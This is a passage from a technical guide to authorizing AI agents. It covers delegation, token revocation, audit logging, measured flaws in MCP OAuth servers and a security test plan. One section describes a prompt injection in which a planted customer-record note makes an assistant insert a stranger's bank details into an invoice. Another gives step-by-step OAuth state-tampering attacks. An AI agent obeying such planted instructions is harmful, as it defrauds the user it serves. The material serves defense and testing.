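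Offline narrowing gives a company less control than a central server does. The server can check that the expenses agent exists and that company policy allows it to handle travel costs. With offline narrowing, the invoicing agent can give a $50 token to any program, and the billing service may learn of that program only when the invoice arrives. Neither format records by default who added a restriction. Tokens in both formats are also bearer tokens unless the issuer or a holder adds a restriction that requires a particular key. A company that mainly wants accountability should therefore use the central server. Offline narrowing makes more sense for one that runs many brief, low-value subtasks.

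### Delegation schemes for agents

Research systems from 2025 and 2026 combine these techniques with agent-specific features. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes several that would each change Ana's chain differently.

| System | What it adds | What it would do in Ana's chain |
|---|---|---|
| SAGA | Separates permission to contact an agent from permission for later requests | Let the assistant reach the invoicing agent without yet allowing an invoice |
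| AIP | Signed credentials that tie authority to a specific invocation | Stop the expenses agent from reusing its authority for another call |
| CAPMAS | Macaroons whose scope a system selects by the meaning of the task | Choose the travel permission automatically, then prevent later agents from widening it |
| SUDP | A custodian that holds the credentials and executes only the operation the user approved | Create the $480 invoice itself, so that no agent holds a billing token |
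| Bounded Agents | A record of each session's history, scope and budget | Refuse an invoice that would take the total above $500 |

The cryptography in CAPMAS guarantees only that an agent can't broaden the scope it receives. If the scope selection chooses "manage expenses" when the task needs only "add travel cost", the macaroon still gives the expenses agent the broader scope.

Bounded Agents comes closest to solving the $750 problem and includes a formal result about how restrictions combine. According to the survey, that result assumes that the restrictions are adequate and that the system makes admission decisions one at a time. The billing service's running total also depends on the second condition, which is easy to meet on one server but much harder when the assistant's employer and the billing company each keep part of the record. The result therefore gives good support for a budget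 within one company but little for a budget that spans two.

SUDP has the simplest security argument, because an agent can't leak or pass on a credential it never receives. However, somebody has to run the custodian, and every protected operation has to go through it. Ana also has to approve each operation, which is reasonable for invoices but tedious for customer lookups.

### What deployed standards cannot carry

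Otsuka and colleagues, like Chen and colleagues, find no deployed standard that lets a service verify a whole chain of delegation. In Ana's case, the billing service can verify who issued the last token, but it can't verify for itself that the assistant asked the invoicing agent for help or that the invoicing agent chose the expenses agent.

The gap is wider between companies. An ID-JAG may include an `act` field, but the draft doesn't define how the identity provider should check the agent's own token before filling it in. Parecki and colleagues warn that a client could combine Ana's valid ID token with the token of an unrelated agent and obtain a grant that overstates what that agent may do. They leave the rules for this to later extensions. Until those exist, an ID-JAG reliably identifies Ana and the client, but a company that runs several agents under one client identifier can't rely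 on it to tell them apart.

A grant also covers only one hop. If the billing service has to call a tax company, it needs its own proof of Ana's login from an identity provider that the tax company trusts, or a separate identity chaining agreement with the tax company. It can't reuse the assistant's grant, which is addressed to the billing company. It also can't use Ana's ID token to get a new grant, because the employer's identity provider issued that token to the assistant and will reject it from any other client.

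Restrictions on data are even harder to preserve from one service to the next than restrictions on actions. Ana's permission to read Northwind's record doesn't include permission to send it to a translation service. If the assistant passes the record to the invoicing agent, a standard access token doesn't specify where the record may go next. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* treats this as a general problem, because a restriction has to keep its meaning each time one system translates it into another's terms.

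Sending more information along the chain would help investigators but also show outsiders how a company organizes its agents. Kasselman and colleagues want cross-domain exchanges to disclose only what the receiving side needs for its decision. The billing company may want every agent's name for its records, while Ana's employer may want to reveal only the assistant's.

An operator can avoid many of these problems by giving helper agents work but no authority. The expenses agent could return "taxi, $50" to the invoicing agent as text, and the invoicing agent could return a complete draft to the assistant. The assistant would then create the invoice with its own token, and the billing service would need to check only one agent and one limit. The helpers could still supply a wrong figure, so the assistant should show Ana the final amount before it sends the invoice.

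## Limiting, revoking and auditing access in use

At 14:02, Ana's assistant exchanges a grant from her employer's identity provider for an access token to the billing service. At 14:05, an administrator notices strange invoices and withdraws the assistant's access. The identity provider stops issuing grants to the assistant, but the billing service still accepts the token because its signature and audience are valid and it has not expired.

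### A five-minute grant and a 24-hour token

The security vendor SlashID uses these times in SlashID's *Breaking MCP at the Identity Layer* to criticise the ID-JAG flow. The lifetimes come from the specification's own examples, in which Parecki and colleagues give the grant 300 seconds and the access token 86,400:

`86,400 seconds = 24 hours, so the token expires at 14:02 the next day`

`24 hours − 3 minutes = 23 hours 57 minutes of access after the withdrawal`

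The worst case is slightly longer, because the draft lets a client submit an unexpired grant again to get another access token. A hijacked assistant could do this just before 14:07 and keep its access until 14:07 the next day. The draft's examples are also inconsistent about how long the grant lasts. The sample response gives it a lifetime of 300 seconds, but the times inside the sample grant are 1,000 seconds apart, and the receiving server enforces the expiry time inside the grant. With those times, the assistant could redeem the grant as late as 14:18:40.

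The 24-hour token lifetime is only an example, and a questionable one, because it is 288 times as long as the grant's. *Assertion Framework for OAuth 2.0 Client Authentication and Authorization Grants* (Campbell, 2015), the standard behind this kind of grant, advises servers not to issue access tokens that significantly outlive the grant.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | How long access continues after 14:05 | Main cost |
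|---|---|---|
| None | 23 hours 57 minutes | None until something goes wrong |
| Five-minute access tokens | 2 minutes, or about 7 if the assistant reuses its grant | Frequent renewals, which fail if the identity provider is down |
| Introspection on every call | Until the next call, if the billing company's authorization server knows of the withdrawal | An extra request for each call |
| Revocation request | Until the next call, if the billing service checks for revoked tokens | Somebody who holds the token must send the request |
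| Shared security signal | Near real time | Both companies must build and monitor the connection |

Short token lifetimes put less load on the identity provider than one might expect. If 1,000 employees' assistants each renew a token every five minutes during an eight-hour day, the provider handles 96,000 renewals, or about 3.3 per second. Its availability is a bigger concern, as it is with short-lived workload credentials. By default, Microsoft gives access tokens a random lifetime between 60 and 90 minutes.

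With introspection, a billing service asks its authorization server whether a token is still active each time an assistant calls the service. If 1,000 assistants each make 2,000 calls in an eight-hour day, the server must answer two million queries, or about 69 per second. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) allows the service to cache the answers, but a revoked token then keeps working until the cached answer expires. Caching answers for one minute would cut the load to at most 480,000 queries a day. The service could also use cached answers for reading invoices and make a fresh query before creating one.

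Introspection alone doesn't solve the 14:05 problem, because the administrator changed a rule at the employer's identity provider, while the billing service queries the billing company's authorization server. Unless that server is notified of the change, it will keep reporting the token as active.

The standard revocation request has a similar limit. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) designed it for a client that no longer needs a token. An assistant working as intended can send one after each task, but the operator can't rely on a hijacked assistant to do so. The billing service may also accept a revoked token if it only checks signatures. In that case, according to *Revoking Access*, an online OAuth guide, the operator can either wait for the token to expire or send its services a list of revoked token identifiers. Short lifetimes keep this list small,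 because the operator can drop each entry when its token expires.

Shared signals carry the news between companies. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework specifies how one company sends signed security events to another, and its Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines events such as the end of a session. The employer's identity provider might send this at 14:05:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.employer.example",
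  "aud": "https://login.billing.example",
  "iat": 1796479500,
  "jti": "e-90b3",
  "sub_id": { "format": "iss_sub",
              "iss": "https://login.employer.example",
              "sub": "ana-5521" },
  "events": {
    "https://schemas.openid.net/secevent/caep/event-type/session-revoked":
      { "initiating_entity": "admin" }
  }
}
```

This event names Ana, so it could also end her own session at the billing company. To cut off only the assistant, the two companies must agree on a subject that also identifies the application. In their draft, Kasselman and colleagues require anyone who receives such a signal to stop relying on cached decisions and revoked tokens, but they make subscribing to signals optional. The IETF's WIMSE group has since adopted the draft, according to its September 2026 status page.

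Signals can make long-lived tokens reasonable. When both the client and the service support Microsoft's version, Microsoft may extend a token's lifetime to between 24 and 28 hours, because it can revoke the token in near real time if, for example, an administrator disables the account. However, if the event stream breaks and nobody notices, a token that should be revoked can keep working until it expires. Two companies connecting for the first time should therefore use short-lived tokens even if they also exchange signals. IDPro, a professional body for identity specialists, likewise treats token lifetime as most important where real-time revocation is unavailable.

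### Refresh tokens

A short-lived access token gives little protection if a thief also has a refresh token. With a refresh token that lasts 90 days, the thief could obtain 25,920 five-minute access tokens in a row.

In the ID-JAG flow, the employer's identity provider issues the assistant's refresh token, so the administrator can cancel it there. In the ordinary approval flow, the billing company issues its own refresh token, which keeps working after the employer changes its rules. Under Lodderstedt's final draft of the revocation standard, a server that cancels a refresh token should also cancel the access tokens from the same approval, if it supports revoking access tokens.

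Replacing the refresh token at every use exposes a theft only if both the thief and the real client try to use the chain of tokens. Duende Software points out that a thief can wait until the user's session ends and the real client is no longer there to reveal the conflict, then use the last token. An idle limit restricts how long the thief can wait, but it has to fit the agent's schedule. An agent that sends invoices on the last day of each month would lose access under a 30-day idle limit whenever two runs were 31 days apart.

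### The theft of Drift's tokens

Drift is an AI chat tool for company websites, sold by Salesloft. Customers connect it to other services, including the customer database Salesforce, and Drift stores an OAuth token for each connection. In August 2025, an attacker used stolen Drift tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's Threat Intelligence Group said more than 700 organizations were potentially affected.

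| Step | Control that could have stopped or limited it |
|---|---|
| Between March and June 2025, the attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account | Stronger logins and monitoring for source code |
| The attacker entered Drift's cloud environment and took customers' OAuth tokens | Encrypting the tokens with a key held outside that environment |
| From 8 August, the attacker used the tokens to connect to customers' Salesforce accounts | Accepting the tokens only from Drift's network addresses, or binding them to a key in secure hardware |
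| The attacker exported records in bulk | Narrower permissions, export limits and alerts |
| The attacker searched the records for cloud keys, passwords and database tokens | Keeping secrets out of support tickets |
| The tokens kept working until Salesloft and Salesforce revoked them on 20 August | Earlier detection |

The identity company Okta, also a Drift customer, reported that its restriction on network addresses blocked an attempt to use a stolen token. This control is simple and needs no new standard, but it suits a hosted service with stable addresses better than an agent on a laptop.

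Introspection wouldn't have helped before 20 August, because the tokens were still active. Shared signals wouldn't have helped until somebody detected the theft. Shorter-lived access tokens would have made little difference if the attacker also held refresh tokens, and Salesloft and Salesforce revoked both kinds. Revocation worked, but it came 12 days after the exports began.

### Valid authority and hostile instructions

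An attacker can also influence the agent that holds the token without stealing the token, as with the note in a customer record that leads the agent to put a stranger's bank details on Ana's invoice. Suppose the note reached Northwind's record through a public contact form and the invoice is for $480.

Proof of possession doesn't prevent this, because the assistant holds the key and signs the fraudulent request itself. Signing the body of the request doesn't help either, because the wrong account number was already in the body when the assistant signed it.

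*Agent IAM Is Not Service IAM*, a tianpan.co blog post on identity and access management (IAM), observes that a service's log records who called the API but not why the agent called it. The post also objects to permissions that expire after a set time rather than when the task ends. If the assistant finishes Ana's invoice in four minutes but its token lasts an hour, a hostile document it reads in the remaining 56 minutes can still cause it to use the token.

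The post goes beyond incremental consent and proposes that agents also release each permission after the step that needed it. This would stop the note from triggering an invoice while the assistant is only supposed to be reading records. It wouldn't stop the fraud in Ana's task, because the note stays in the model's context and the assistant legitimately receives the invoice permission next.

### Deciding at each action

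When an authorization server issues a token, it has no information about which documents the agent will read or which arguments its model will choose. A check at each action can use that information. Conditions may also have changed since the token was issued. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* gives the examples of a helper agent that continues after its parent has changed the plan and a retry that repeats an operation whose outcome is unknown. Ana's customer could receive two invoices if the first request succeeded but its reply was lost.

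The survey describes checks at several points between the model and the service:

| System | What it checks | Effect on the fraudulent invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | Each tool call and its arguments against a policy | Blocks it if the policy lists the permitted bank accounts |
| ToolFence | Where sensitive argument values came from, and call budgets | Blocks it if account numbers may come only from the billing company's settings |
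| VIGIL | The order of calls and the flow of values between them | Blocks it if Ana must approve the account first |
| ceLLMate | Requests leaving a browser | Can catch it if the agent uses a website instead of the tool |
| ZTAC | Whether an operation reaches the exact object that was authorized | Allows it, because the customer and the service are correct |

Each of these results depends on someone writing the right rule. A Progent policy that limited only the customer and the amount would let the $480 invoice through. The monitor also has to cover every route to the service, which is why some systems watch browser traffic or confine whole processes.

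Rules about where a value came from fit this attack best, since the $480 and the account number came from the same record but only the account number should need a trusted source. But tracking sources is difficult. According to the tianpan.co post, an agent can lose the source labels when it summarises its own context, and an attacker may persuade the user to repeat the hostile instruction.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that tracks the source of each value and checks every tool call against a policy. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted attacks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee in force, compared with 84% for the same kind of undefended agent. It typically needed nearly three times as much model input and output. The guarantee covers the agent's actions, so a planted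 note could still make a written summary wrong. These results suggest that strong checks are practical for invoices but probably require too much computation for every casual lookup.

Mistaken refusals add another cost, which grows with the number of checks. If a check wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate calls and a task makes 50 calls, the chance of at least one interruption is:

`1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%`

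If only two of those calls change anything, and the operator applies the error-prone check only to those two, the chance falls to about 2%. A sensible design therefore applies fixed rules to every call and saves model-based checks and questions to the user for calls that move money, send data outside the company or delete records.

Narrow tokens are still useful when each action is checked. If Ana's approval had named the bank account, the billing service could have rejected the invoice without any information about the note. Per-action checks add the most when nobody can list the details in advance and the agent therefore needs broad permission. The token then sets an outer limit that holds even if the agent's own monitor fails.

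### What an audit record must hold

The employer's identity provider records that it issued a grant at 14:02, but not what the assistant did with the resulting token. In an example from SlashID, an agent with a token for reading chat messages copies every channel within a minute. The service that receives the calls must therefore keep its own records, and the two companies need a shared identifier to match the two sets of records.

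The first seven rows below are the minimum contents of an audit event, according to Kasselman and colleagues. The next two are among the further fields recommended by NHIMG, which publishes guidance on non-human identities. The last row follows from the emphasis in the tianpan.co post on why an agent acted.

| Field | Example for Ana's invoice |
|---|---|
| Authenticated agent | The assistant's client identifier |
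| User or system it acted for | `ana-5521` |
| Resource or tool | The billing service's `create_invoice` |
| Action and decision | Create an invoice for $480; allowed |
| Time and transaction number | 14:03:12, `t-5510` |
| Risk or security state behind the decision | No warnings for the assistant's host |
| Later revocation or repair, and its cause | Access withdrawn at 14:05 after a fraud report |
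| Policy version and approval state | Version 31; Ana approved up to $500 |
| Outcome | Invoice 88 created |
| Source of the instruction and of each sensitive value | Ana's message; account number from a CRM note |

The source field matters most in this case. Without it, an investigator can establish that the assistant created invoice 88 for Ana but may never connect the invoice to the contact form. The billing company can't fill in this field, because only the assistant's software can access the model's context. An IETF draft on auditing agents similarly calls for records that link the user's intent, the delegation, the authorization and the execution.

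Records should contain a token's identifier or hash instead of the token itself, so that the log doesn't become a store of working credentials. They also have to be tamper-evident. One common method includes the hash of the previous record in each new one:

`h(n) = SHA256(h(n−1) + record n)`

If an intruder changes a record in a hash-chained audit log, every later hash stops matching. The intruder could recompute them all, so the operator should regularly copy the latest hash to a system the intruder can't reach. This method exposes changes to old records, but it can't show whether the entries were true when a compromised program wrote them.

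### Owners, inventory and retirement

A non-human identity is any account, key or registration that software uses to authenticate. For each one, an operator should record a named owner and backup owner, its purpose, the services and permissions it uses, where its credentials are stored, when it last made a call, and the date of its next review.

The identity provider's list is an incomplete starting point. In SlashID's example, a developer adds a local MCP server to a settings file and gives it a personal access token. That server never contacts an authorization server, so it never appears in the identity provider's logs. SlashID sells software that finds such connections. An operator can also find many of them by searching managed laptops for configuration files and collecting each service's list of connected applications and keys.

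When an owner changes jobs, the identity needs a new owner before the old one leaves. If nobody accepts it, the operator should disable it. Disabling is safer than deleting at first, because a credential that has been idle for 60 days may belong to a quarterly job. If the owner confirms that the software is finished, the operator can retire it in this order:

1. Stop the software and remove its right to obtain new credentials.
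2. Revoke its refresh tokens at every authorization server that issued one.
3. Revoke its access tokens, or wait for the longest-lived one to expire.
4. Delete its API keys, client registrations and access rules, including those at other companies.
5. Keep its audit records, and set an alert for any further use of its identifier.

The order of revocation matters because software that still holds a refresh token can replace an access token as soon as the operator revokes it. Shared agents pose another problem. If two teams have authorized the same invoicing agent and one team withdraws, revoking all of the agent's access would break the other team's work. VERA, a research system described in the November survey, avoids this by recording delegations as a graph. It removes the withdrawn link and keeps the shared agent's access while at least one independent path of authorization remains.

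## Testing a deployment

The billing company's servers may fail to enforce its rules for redirect URIs, PKCE and token audiences, even if the rules are sound. The most detailed evidence on how often this happens is the May 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues, led from Fudan University, which examined remote MCP servers on the public internet.

### From 7,973 servers to 119

The researchers used FOFA and Shodan, search engines that index internet-connected machines, to look for traces of MCP such as the header `mcp-session-id`. After removing duplicates with the same address and port, they had 28,715 candidates. They sent each one the message that opens an MCP connection and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply. They checked 100 of these by hand, and 99 were MCP servers.

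| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Most of the unauthenticated servers the team sampled were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one was a company's internal CRM server, which let anyone query more than 5,000 records, including customers' names, phone numbers and addresses.

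The team then looked for OAuth servers it could test from start to finish. It kept only those that advertised DCR, because registering by hand at each of the others would have taken too long.

| Reason for removal | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| (All OAuth servers) | | 2,428 |
| Advertised no registration address | 1,310 | 1,118 |
| Duplicated another server | 387 | 731 |
| Required no authentication after all | 32 | 699 |
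| Could not be tested | 573 | 126 |
| Sent the browser back without any user interaction | 7 | 119 |

Of the 573 untestable servers, 316 had strict enterprise access controls, 207 had connection or other failures, and 50 returned a 404 ("not found") error at the registration address they advertised.

### The nine flaws

The researchers connected to each server with VS Code's Copilot and routed the traffic through Burp Suite, a tool for recording and altering web requests. Their plugin matched each authorization request to its callback and token exchange. It detected some flaws from this traffic alone and tested for others by altering a request and checking whether the server accepted it. A person inspected the approval pages.

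| Flaw | What the server does | Servers (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious DCR binding | Lets an anonymous client register any redirect URI | 114 |
| PKCE downgrade | Accepts a request with no code challenge, or with the weak `plain` method | 81 |
| Consent page bypass | Doesn't show the user the redirect URI | 72 |
| Open redirect | Accepts a redirect URI that differs from the registered one | 28 |
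| Blind client trust | Accepts a `client_id` that nobody registered | 12 |
| Layer inconsistency | Requires PKCE from MCP clients but omits it upstream | 12 |
| Nested context pollution | Trusts an altered return address inside `state` | 7 |
| Code replay | Exchanges the same code more than once | 6 |
| Weak state | Allows a missing or predictable `state` | 3 |

Every server had at least one flaw, and the team confirmed 325 in total. The plugin also raised 54 false alarms. In 43 of these, it stopped after five redirects and missed a check that the server made later.

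The PKCE figure needs interpretation. With `plain`, the code challenge is the verifier itself, so anyone who can read the authorization request can redeem the code. The effect of a missing challenge is less clear. In one case from the study, a document service accepted both an attacker's redirect URI and a request without PKCE, and Zhou and colleagues present the attack as a combination of the two flaws. But the open redirect was enough on its own, because the attacker wrote the link and could have included his own challenge, then redeemed the code with the matching verifier.

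A missing challenge does more harm when a client relies on PKCE instead of `state` to detect forged callbacks. An attacker can request a code for his own account without a challenge, and a server that ignores the assistant's verifier will then issue the assistant a token for that account. The IETF's best current practice prevents this by requiring servers to reject a verifier if the request had no challenge. The count of 81 doesn't separate servers that break this rule from those that only let clients skip PKCE.

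### Servers that call an upstream service

Of the 119 servers, 81 also act as OAuth clients of another service. (The match with the PKCE count is a coincidence.) Like the proxy in the confused deputy attack, each of these servers handles two OAuth flows, one with the MCP client and one with the upstream login server.

At 12 servers, the proxy required PKCE in the first flow but didn't use it in the second. PKCE in the first flow protects only the code that the proxy issues to the assistant, so the login server's code remains open to code injection if it leaks on its way to the proxy.

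The proxy also has to remember where to send Ana's browser when the login server returns it. Of the 81 servers, 40 put this information inside the `state` value of the upstream request. Decoded, it might look like this:

```
{
  "client_id": "c-81f3a",
  "redirect_uri": "https://assistant.employer.example/callback"
}
```

If the proxy doesn't protect this value, an attacker can use it to steal Ana's access.

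1. He starts a login at the proxy and copies the link to the upstream login server.
2. He decodes `state`, replaces the redirect URI with his own address, and encodes it again.
3. He sends Ana the link. She sees the genuine login page and approves, or the server remembers her earlier approval.
4. The login server returns her browser to the proxy with a valid code and the altered `state`.
5. The proxy reads the attacker's address from `state` and sends its own code there.

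Zhou and colleagues confirmed this flaw at seven servers, including one that manages database projects. Obsidian Security found it at an unnamed company where the attacker didn't have to register a client, so restricting redirect URIs at registration would not have prevented the attack. The proxy also passed the upstream token to its clients. That token contained the user's access key, which worked directly at the company's internal API.

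The best fix is to keep the return address on the proxy and put only a random reference to it in `state`. Signing the value would also prevent tampering. Either way, the proxy has to tie `state` to the user's browser. Otherwise, an attacker can copy a link from his own login and send it to the user unaltered.

### How far the rates apply

The 119 servers make up about 5% of the OAuth servers in the study, and the team selected them because they supported DCR. The finding that 96% accept any redirect URI therefore doesn't describe OAuth servers in general, let alone all MCP servers. The tested servers may also be less secure than average, because the team had to leave out 316 servers with strict access controls.

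Duplicates affect the larger figures too. More than a third of the 1,118 servers with DCR were copies of others, and the researchers do not report a similar removal of duplicates from the full set of 7,973. If one company ran 50 open copies of a demonstration server at different addresses, all 50 would count toward the 40.55%.

Open registration also works partly by accepting any redirect URI, since a server can't list the addresses of unknown clients. Parad (2025) concluded in *MCP DCR redirect urls as open redirectors* that an MCP service needs a list of approved clients to prevent strangers from using its login server to send users to malicious sites. Parecki replied that the server should authenticate the user first and redirect automatically only to addresses it trusts. The server could then accept an unfamiliar address at registration and still protect users with a clear approval page.

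A more useful measure is how many servers accepted any address and also hid it from the user. The study doesn't report this number, but its counts imply a minimum:

`114 + 72 − 119 = 67 servers`

At least 56% of the tested servers therefore gave users little chance of noticing the attack. This minimum is uncertain because the nine figures add up to 335 flaws, ten more than the stated total. If all ten extra flaws belonged to the two counts used here, the minimum would fall to 57 servers. Zhou and colleagues also give the PKCE rate as both 68.1% and 67.5%, and call PKCE the most prevalent flaw although arbitrary redirect URIs were more common. In one passage they describe all OAuth servers as supporting DCR, when 1,118 of 2,428 did. These errors don't change the main findings, but they make small differences between the rates unreliable.

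The tests predate MCP's July 2026 rules, which require servers that accept client metadata documents to show the redirect hostname. They covered only how a client obtains a token, so a server could pass all nine and still accept tokens meant for another service.

### Later measurements

Later studies count how many servers require authentication, but none of those below repeats the OAuth tests. In *Exposed by Design* (2026), Padilla audited 414 servers in July 2026 and found that 380 (91.8%) lacked OAuth. That looks much worse than the Fudan-led result, but Padilla had excluded servers that returned authentication errors, which removed many protected ones. Servers without OAuth may also have other protection. In one of his scans, 106 of 464 servers (23%) let anyone use their tools without a credential. Three days later, 193 of the 464 had disappeared, so such figures date quickly.

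Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 1,000 entries from the official MCP registry for *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*. Authentication blocked their requests at 292 entries in October 2026 and at 275 in November. Of the 549 that revealed their protocol version in November, 400 showed support only for versions older than the July revision. This suggests that many operators have not yet adopted that revision, although a server's protocol version doesn't determine how its login server behaves.

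Source code gives a lower estimate of exposure. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) scanned the code of 14,353 servers from an August 2026 copy of the registry and found unauthenticated network exposure in 9.57%. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) reports that 63 of 76 reachable servers required authentication in June 2025, but 56 of the 76 ran on Smithery, a hosting platform whose gateway handles logins. Only ten of the other 20 required authentication. The studies' results probably differ more because of where the researchers looked than because of any change over time.

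### Caller identity confusion

A server can check one caller's login correctly and then fail to track which caller it authorized. Suppose the billing company's MCP server checks the assistant's token on the first call, connects to the ledger, and records only that it is "authorized". If the employer's lunch-menu bot then sends a `create_invoice` call with no token, the server uses the open connection and creates the invoice. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calls this caller identity confusion. The bot needs no stolen credential, because the server applies one caller's authorization to everyone who can reach it.

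One research tool finds where each tool call enters a server's code and traces the paths from there to sensitive operations, such as running a command or reading a file. It searches each path for an authorization check that applies to the current caller. If the code alone doesn't show whether there is one, it runs the server and tries the call.

They applied it to 6,137 open-source projects in Python and JavaScript or TypeScript and classed 2,846, or 46.4%, as vulnerable.

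| Pattern | Projects |
|---|---|
| No authorization check | 1,279 |
| One check, whose result the server stores and reuses | 242 |
| Checks while running that rely on shared memory or don't cover every call | 1,639 |

These add up to more than 2,846, so some projects evidently show more than one pattern. The tool classed 2,554 projects as secure, which leaves 737 in neither group. Of the projects it classified, 52.7% were vulnerable. Popular projects were not more secure. Only 34.8% of those with more than 1,000 GitHub stars were secure, compared with 48.1% of those with up to 50.

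These rates describe code, and many of the projects may have no users, since about 85% had 50 stars or fewer. A program that runs on one person's laptop and accepts calls only from that person's assistant may contain the pattern but give an attacker no way to exploit it. The tool also missed 8% to 10% of authorization checks in a test on 100 projects, and a missed check can make a safe project look vulnerable. In a separate analysis of 87 popular MCP projects, Huang and colleagues found a much less common but far more serious problem. Eight projects had authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands on the server.

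To prevent the confusion, a server should verify the token on every request and store each user's upstream connection separately. When a server hands out a reference, such as the number of a draft invoice, Model Context Protocol's guidance recommends storing the data under both the user's identity and the reference, so that another user who guesses the number can't open the draft.

### A test plan for the server's owner

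Existing compatibility tests mostly confirm that valid requests work. OpenID Foundation's *Gartner IAM Summit MCP Security Interop 1* (2026), for example, has a client present a valid metadata document and complete a login. In January 2026, the conformance tests from Model Context Protocol (2026) supplied a fake authorization server, which helps test an MCP server but does not test the company's own login system. A server that accepted every request could pass many of these tests, so the owner also has to send requests that should fail.

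The billing company should use a staging copy of its service with two test users, two browsers and a web domain it controls. It should first complete a normal login, then change one value at a time. Otherwise a typing mistake could cause a refusal that looks like a working defense. Testers should follow every redirect to the end before recording a failure.

The first tests cover access without a login, and registration.

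| Test | Expected response | Failing response | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List the tools and call a harmless one without a token, using both the old and new protocol | 401, with the address of the login metadata | A private tool list or data | Check the token before handling any request |
| 2. Read the authorization server's metadata | `S256` is the only PKCE method listed | No method listed, or `plain` included | Correct the settings and the metadata |
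| 3. Register a client anonymously with a redirect URI on the test domain | `invalid_redirect_uri`, unless the company has chosen open registration | `201 Created` despite a policy against it | Allow only approved redirect URIs, or replace DCR with metadata documents |
| 4. Use a metadata document address that leads to a test machine on the private network | An error, and no request reaches the machine | The machine logs a request | Block private addresses whenever the server fetches a file |

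If test 1 fails, the owner should fix that first, because an attacker who can call the tools directly doesn't need to attack the login. A company that keeps open registration should pay particular attention to tests 7 and 8.

| Test | Expected response | Failing response | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5. Start a login with an invented `client_id` | An error on the server's own page | The login continues and produces a code | Look up the client before showing the approval page |
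| 6. Change the redirect URI's domain, add a path, then write an IP address as a single number | An error on the server's own page | The browser reaches the changed address | Compare the whole URI with the registered one |
| 7. Request an invalid scope from a self-registered client | An error on the server's own page | The browser goes to the test domain before anyone clicks | Never redirect automatically to an untrusted address |
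| 8. Read the approval page | Client name, permissions and redirect hostname, with a warning for `localhost` | Any of these is missing | Add it to the page |
| 9. Leave out the code challenge, then try `plain` | `invalid_request` | A code | Require `S256` |
| 10. Redeem a code with the wrong verifier | `invalid_grant` | A token | Compare the verifier with the stored challenge |
| 11. Redeem the same code twice with the right verifier | `invalid_grant` the second time, and the first token stops working | A second token | Mark the code as used in the same step that issues the token |

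If test 9 produces a code without a challenge, the tester should try to redeem that code with a verifier. If the server issues a token, it is open to the forged callback attack.

The next four tests apply only if the MCP server passes users on to another login server.

| Test | Expected response | Failing response | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12. Start two logins and compare the upstream requests | Each has a new random `state` and an `S256` challenge | A repeated `state` or no challenge | Generate both afresh for every login |
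| 13. Alter the upstream `state` before logging in | The proxy rejects the callback | The proxy issues a code | Keep the return address on the proxy |
| 14. Approve a client in one browser, then open the upstream link in the other | The proxy rejects the callback | The client receives a code | Tie `state` to a cookie set after approval |
| 15. Connect a second client as the same user | A new approval page | A code without approval | Record approvals for each pair of user and client |

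The proxy should also delete each `state` value after use and let unused values expire. The Model Context Protocol suggests an expiry time of ten minutes. The last group of tests checks what the service does with a token.

| Test | Expected response | Failing response | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16. Send a valid token issued for another service | 401 with `invalid_token` | Data | Check the audience on every request |
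| 17. Compare the token the MCP server receives with the one it sends upstream | Two different tokens | The same token | Obtain a separate upstream token |
| 18. Create an invoice with a token that only allows reading | 403 with `insufficient_scope` | A new invoice | Check the scope for each tool |
| 19. Connect as the first user, then call without a token and with the second user's token | 401, then only the second user's data | The first user's data either time | Verify every request and store upstream connections by user |
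| 20. Open the first user's draft invoice with the second user's token | A refusal | The draft | Store drafts under the user's identity |

After a repair, the owner should repeat the registration and redirect tests with a client that registered before the change, since Square's fix left older clients exposed. The owner should also run the whole plan as part of each release, because a new tool may lack the checks that protect the old ones. Kraishan found that 51.1% of servers with more than one version had changed what they advertised between versions.

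## Choosing between existing standards and new agent protocols

Even if the billing company passed all of those tests, it would still have to decide which protocols to support next. Two of the main proposals for agents are both called AAuth, which prompted Flanagan (2026) to write *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, a guide to the proposals. *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) presents a new protocol designed around agents that hold their own keys. *AAuth* (Rosenberg and White, 2025) extends OAuth to agents that people reach by phone or text message. Another proposal, the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), combines existing standards.

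### AIMS: agents as workloads

In *Assembly Required*, Lombardo argues that identity specialists already have the standards they need for agents and lack only a plan for combining them. He says new proposals kept reinventing token formats and credential lifecycles that companies had used for years to run services and containers. Lombardo works at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and wrote AIMS with Kasselman and four others.

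AIMS arranges the existing parts in layers, each of which depends on the ones below it.

| Layer, from the bottom | What Ana's employer might use |
|---|---|
| Identifier | One SPIFFE identifier for the assistant |
| Credentials | A short-lived certificate or key-bound token |
| Provisioning | Checks on the software and its host at each renewal |
| Authentication | Mutual TLS or signed requests |
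| Authorization | OAuth access tokens |
| Monitoring and repair | Audit records and shared security signals |

Kasselman and colleagues leave the top layers, policy and compliance, to each organization. The parties fill OAuth's four roles, with an additional server that issues workload identities. The assistant holds a workload credential and OAuth access tokens. When it meets an unknown service, it reads the published metadata to find the authorization server, then identifies itself with a client ID metadata document or dynamic registration.

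Lombardo concedes that some parts are missing. CIBA, the procedure for approval on a second device, doesn't let a service ask for approval in the middle of an operation. A follow-on draft, OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge, would let the billing service issue a signed challenge when an invoice needs Ana's confirmation. The assistant would pass the challenge to a client that presents it to an authorization server. That server would ask Ana and issue a token for that transaction only.

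### Hardt's AAuth: a key for every agent

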